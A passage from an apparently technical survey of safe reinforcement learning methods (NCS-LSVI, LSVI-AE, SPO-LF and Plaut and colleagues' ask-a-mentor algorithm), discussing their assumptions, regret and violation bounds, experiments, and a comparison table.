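Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on their example of a car merging at an intersection. Episodes lasted three steps, and six features described the car's position, speed and control inputs. A trained collision-avoidance module blocked intermediate speeds at the start, and the learner had to learn which actions would keep the car in its lane. They ran initial exploration phases of 1, 300 and 2,000 episodes. The car never left its lane in these runs, and regret was sublinear with 2,000 episodes of initial exploration. In a version without the other car, where the choices are star-convex, the learner achieved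 sublinear regret without an initial exploration phase.

The theorem does not cover these runs, because it would require a first phase of at least 19,000 episodes for six features, three steps and ε = 0.1. The description also gives a total of 1,000 episodes, which is incompatible with a first phase of 2,000. Because the module prevented collisions, the experiment tested only whether the learner could stay in its lane safely.

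### Accepting some violations

LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration), the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, needs no seed, no star convexity and no Lipschitz condition. Every state must have a safe action, but the learner does not have to know which one. Rewards and transitions are again linear in the features. The safety cost can be linear or a more general function with a bounded norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

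LSVI-NEW adds the confidence width to its cost estimate, while LSVI-AE subtracts it. With an estimated slope of 0.6 and a width of 0.2, LSVI-NEW certifies speeds only up to 0.75. Suppose the machine can run at speeds up to 1.5 and its reward keeps rising with speed. LSVI-AE uses a slope of 0.4 and treats every speed up to 1.5 as safe, although the true cost at 1.5 is 1.1, above the limit of 0.8. Even when the width falls to 0.05, LSVI-AE allows speeds up to about 1.09, where the cost is about 0.85.

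The learner picks the action with the highest value of

estimated future reward − Z · (estimated amount over the limit),

where the last term is zero for actions that appear safe. The penalty factor Z grows with every observed violation, and the algorithm also forces it to grow at least as fast as the number of episodes. Actions that still look unsafe after many readings therefore become too expensive to choose.

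Wei and colleagues prove that regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors. For linear costs, total violations are of order H√(dK). If the hidden constants were 1, two features and 10,000 episodes of ten steps would give total violations of about 1,400, or 0.014 per step. After a million episodes, the total would be ten times as high and the average per step a tenth as high. They also prove that total violations must grow at least in proportion to √(HK), so no algorithm could improve the dependence on K.

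Whether this is acceptable depends on how the harm grows with the size of a violation. The theorem bounds the total amount by which steps exceed the limit. A total of 100 could come from 10,000 steps that are each 0.01 over, which might only cause some extra wear, or from 100 steps that are each 1 over. The bound does not protect a motor that a single overload would destroy.

Allowing even very small violations can make an impossible task learnable. A strictly safe learner can never collect the bonus at x = 1, but one that tolerates violations can try full speed and measure the cost directly. If the cost is 0.8001 and the limit is 0.8, running at full speed for 10,000 episodes exceeds the limit by a total of only 1.

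### Predicting safety from sensed features

In driving, a state can be safe while its neighbour is not, for example because a pedestrian is standing in the neighbouring state. A Lipschitz constant over positions would have to be very large to allow for this, and the distance rule would then certify almost nothing. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) presents SPO-LF (safe policy optimisation with a local feature), in which the learner can instead use sensors to detect the features of states within range before it enters them.

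The learner measures reward and safety only in the state it occupies. It uses these measurements to learn how safety depends on the features, and then predicts the safety of the states it can sense. The safety value of a state with feature vector φ is μ(θ · φ), where θ is an unknown weight vector and μ is a known increasing function, such as the identity or the logistic function. If states with pedestrians have had low safety values, the learner can tell that a state ahead with pedestrians is probably unsafe, even if it is right next to a safe one.

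SPO-LF certifies a state by its lower confidence bound and uses the same reachability and return checks as SafeMDP. The lower bound is 0 for states it has not yet sensed, so it never enters them. Within the safe set, it moves toward the state with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. The learner often got stuck in places with little reward, because the states with higher estimates were not yet certified. Wachi and colleagues therefore added a rule that sends it to the most uncertain safe state whenever the safety checks block the move with the highest estimate.

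The method assumes a finite number of states, a safe set to start from and known results for every action. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with enough varied initial data, all visited states are safe with high probability. They also prove that the policy is near-optimal at all but a limited number of steps, although the allowed shortfall does not go to zero. For a linear model with five features, a horizon of 1,000 steps, a noise level of 0.1 and failure probabilities of 0.05, the allowed shortfall at step 1,000 is about 200, out of a maximum total reward of 1,000.

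The first experiment with SPO-LF used a 25-by-25 grid. Each cell had five random features, which determined its safety and reward, so neighbouring cells had nothing in common. SPO-LF could sense a 7-by-7 area in front of it and started with ten safety measurements. It reached a near-optimal policy without any unsafe actions. A learner that ignored safety took 3.4 unsafe actions on average, and one that moved at random took 49. A wider field of view made learning faster. On a 150-by-150 grid, the Gaussian-process methods did not finish in a reasonable time, but SPO-LF could still run. The test favoured SPO-LF in one respect, because its model of safety was exactly right.

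In the second, harder experiment, a robot in the Safety-Gym simulator had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, using laser measurements of its distance from them. Wachi and colleagues divided the area into a 50-by-50 grid and gave each method 40 initial measurements. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF earned rewards comparable to those of three deep reinforcement learning methods and took no unsafe actions. The other three all took some, which is unsurprising because they are designed to limit safety violations on average. Wachi and colleagues consider SPO-LF far from practical for real tasks with continuous states and actions.

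SPO-LF doesn't need safety to be smooth over positions, but it still needs safety to be smooth over features. If μ has a slope of at most L, the safety values of two states differ by at most L times the length of θ times the distance between their feature vectors. The pedestrian causes no problem because the sensor readings give the two positions feature vectors that are far apart. If the sensors failed to detect the pedestrian, both positions could have the same features and therefore the same predicted safety.

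### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask for help does not have to discover every safe action itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without catastrophe is only 37%. The learner never observes the payoffs, and it should ask less often over time.

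To act without asking, it has to infer the right action for a new input from earlier answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can copy the mentor's action from a similar input at little cost, which they call local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x, and π(x) the mentor's action. For some constant L and every two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

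Both payoffs are for the same input x. The inequality compares the mentor's action for x with an action borrowed from x′.

This follows from ordinary Lipschitz continuity if the mentor always takes the best action. Suppose that for each action the payoff is L-Lipschitz in the input, and let D be the distance between x and x′. Then

μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, π(x′)) − LD ≥ μ(x′, π(x)) − LD ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − 2LD.

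The first step replaces x with x′, which changes the payoff by at most LD. The second holds because π(x′) is the best action for x′. The third replaces x′ with x, which changes the payoff by at most another LD. Copying therefore reduces the payoff by at most 2LD, so local generalization holds with constant 2L.

The main text of the paper gets this backwards, saying that local generalization implies Lipschitz continuity. A counterexample is a road that suddenly turns icy, where the ice lowers the payoff of every action from 1 to 0.9. The payoff jumps, but copying an action from the dry side loses no payoff because all actions are equally good on the ice. Local generalization is therefore the weaker assumption, since it allows sudden changes in danger as long as they do not change which action is right.

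Plaut and colleagues also prove that without local generalization, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any deviation from the mentor has a payoff of 0. With 10,000 rounds, about 1,000 sections and 100 questions, the learner can ask about at most a tenth of the sections, so it has about a 90% chance of missing the secret one. About ten inputs will fall in that section, and a single wrong action there is enough to cause a catastrophe. With 100 million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions, the chance of missing the secret section rises to 99%.

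Local generalization alone is not enough either. In another construction, the right action varies independently from section to section. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round by only 0.000025 on average, but about 450,000 mistakes reduce the overall chance to about 0.001%.

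The mentor's policy therefore also has to be simple enough to learn. If it comes from a known class that an ordinary online learner could handle, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret relative to the mentor goes to zero. The algorithm asks the mentor whenever the nearest earlier input with the same proposed action is too far away, and occasionally at random. With n features and T rounds, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. If constants are ignored too, a million rounds would take about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten, so with many features the mentor would have to answer in most rounds.

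The impossibility result without local generalization shows that the learner needs some link between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but not that the link has to be local generalization. Plaut and colleagues suggest Bayesian inference as a possible alternative. The result is even weaker evidence that the condition of Shi and colleagues is needed. Payoffs in the mentor problem measure safety, so local generalization plays the same role there as the linear safety cost does for LSVI-NEW. But nothing in the problem corresponds to the transition half of the condition, because the problem compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, even if the learner's actions influenced that sequence.

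### Comparing the methods

The regret column of the table omits constants and logarithmic factors. LSVI-NEW and SLUCB-QVI also need star convexity, and NCS-LSVI needs the Local Point Assumption.

| Method | What may be unsafe | What must be known | Smoothness assumed | Violations allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | States and actions | Seed safe subgraph, possible next states, reward function | Lipschitz rewards and transitions, linear costs | None, with high probability | dH³√(dK) / margin |
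| SLUCB-QVI | Actions | A safe action in every state | Linear rewards, transitions and costs | None, with high probability | √(d³H⁴K) + dH²√K / margin |
| NCS-LSVI | Actions | A safe action in every state | Linear rewards, transitions and costs | None, with high probability | Order √K, plus the loss in the first phase |
| LSVI-AE | Actions | No safe action | Linear rewards and transitions, linear or kernel-based costs | Total of order H√(dK) for linear costs | √(d³H⁴K) |
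| SPO-LF | States | Safe starting states, the result of every action | Generalised linear reward and safety | None, with high probability | No bound; near-optimal at most steps |
| Algorithm of Plaut and colleagues | Actions | The class of the mentor's policies, with a mentor to ask | Local generalization | Chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's | T^(−1/(2n+1)) relative to the mentor |

LSVI-NEW is the only method in the table that handles unsafe states when transitions are random and their probabilities unknown, so the others are not evidence that it could drop the transition half of its condition. The mixture argument behind SLUCB-QVI is not enough on its own in this setting, because moving an action towards the seed lowers its cost and makes the best action's next states less likely, but does not rule any of them out. If the learner has not yet certified one of those states, it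 has to reject every mixture, however small the weight on the best action. It can then make progress only by learning about that state from readings elsewhere, or by finding actions whose next states change gradually.
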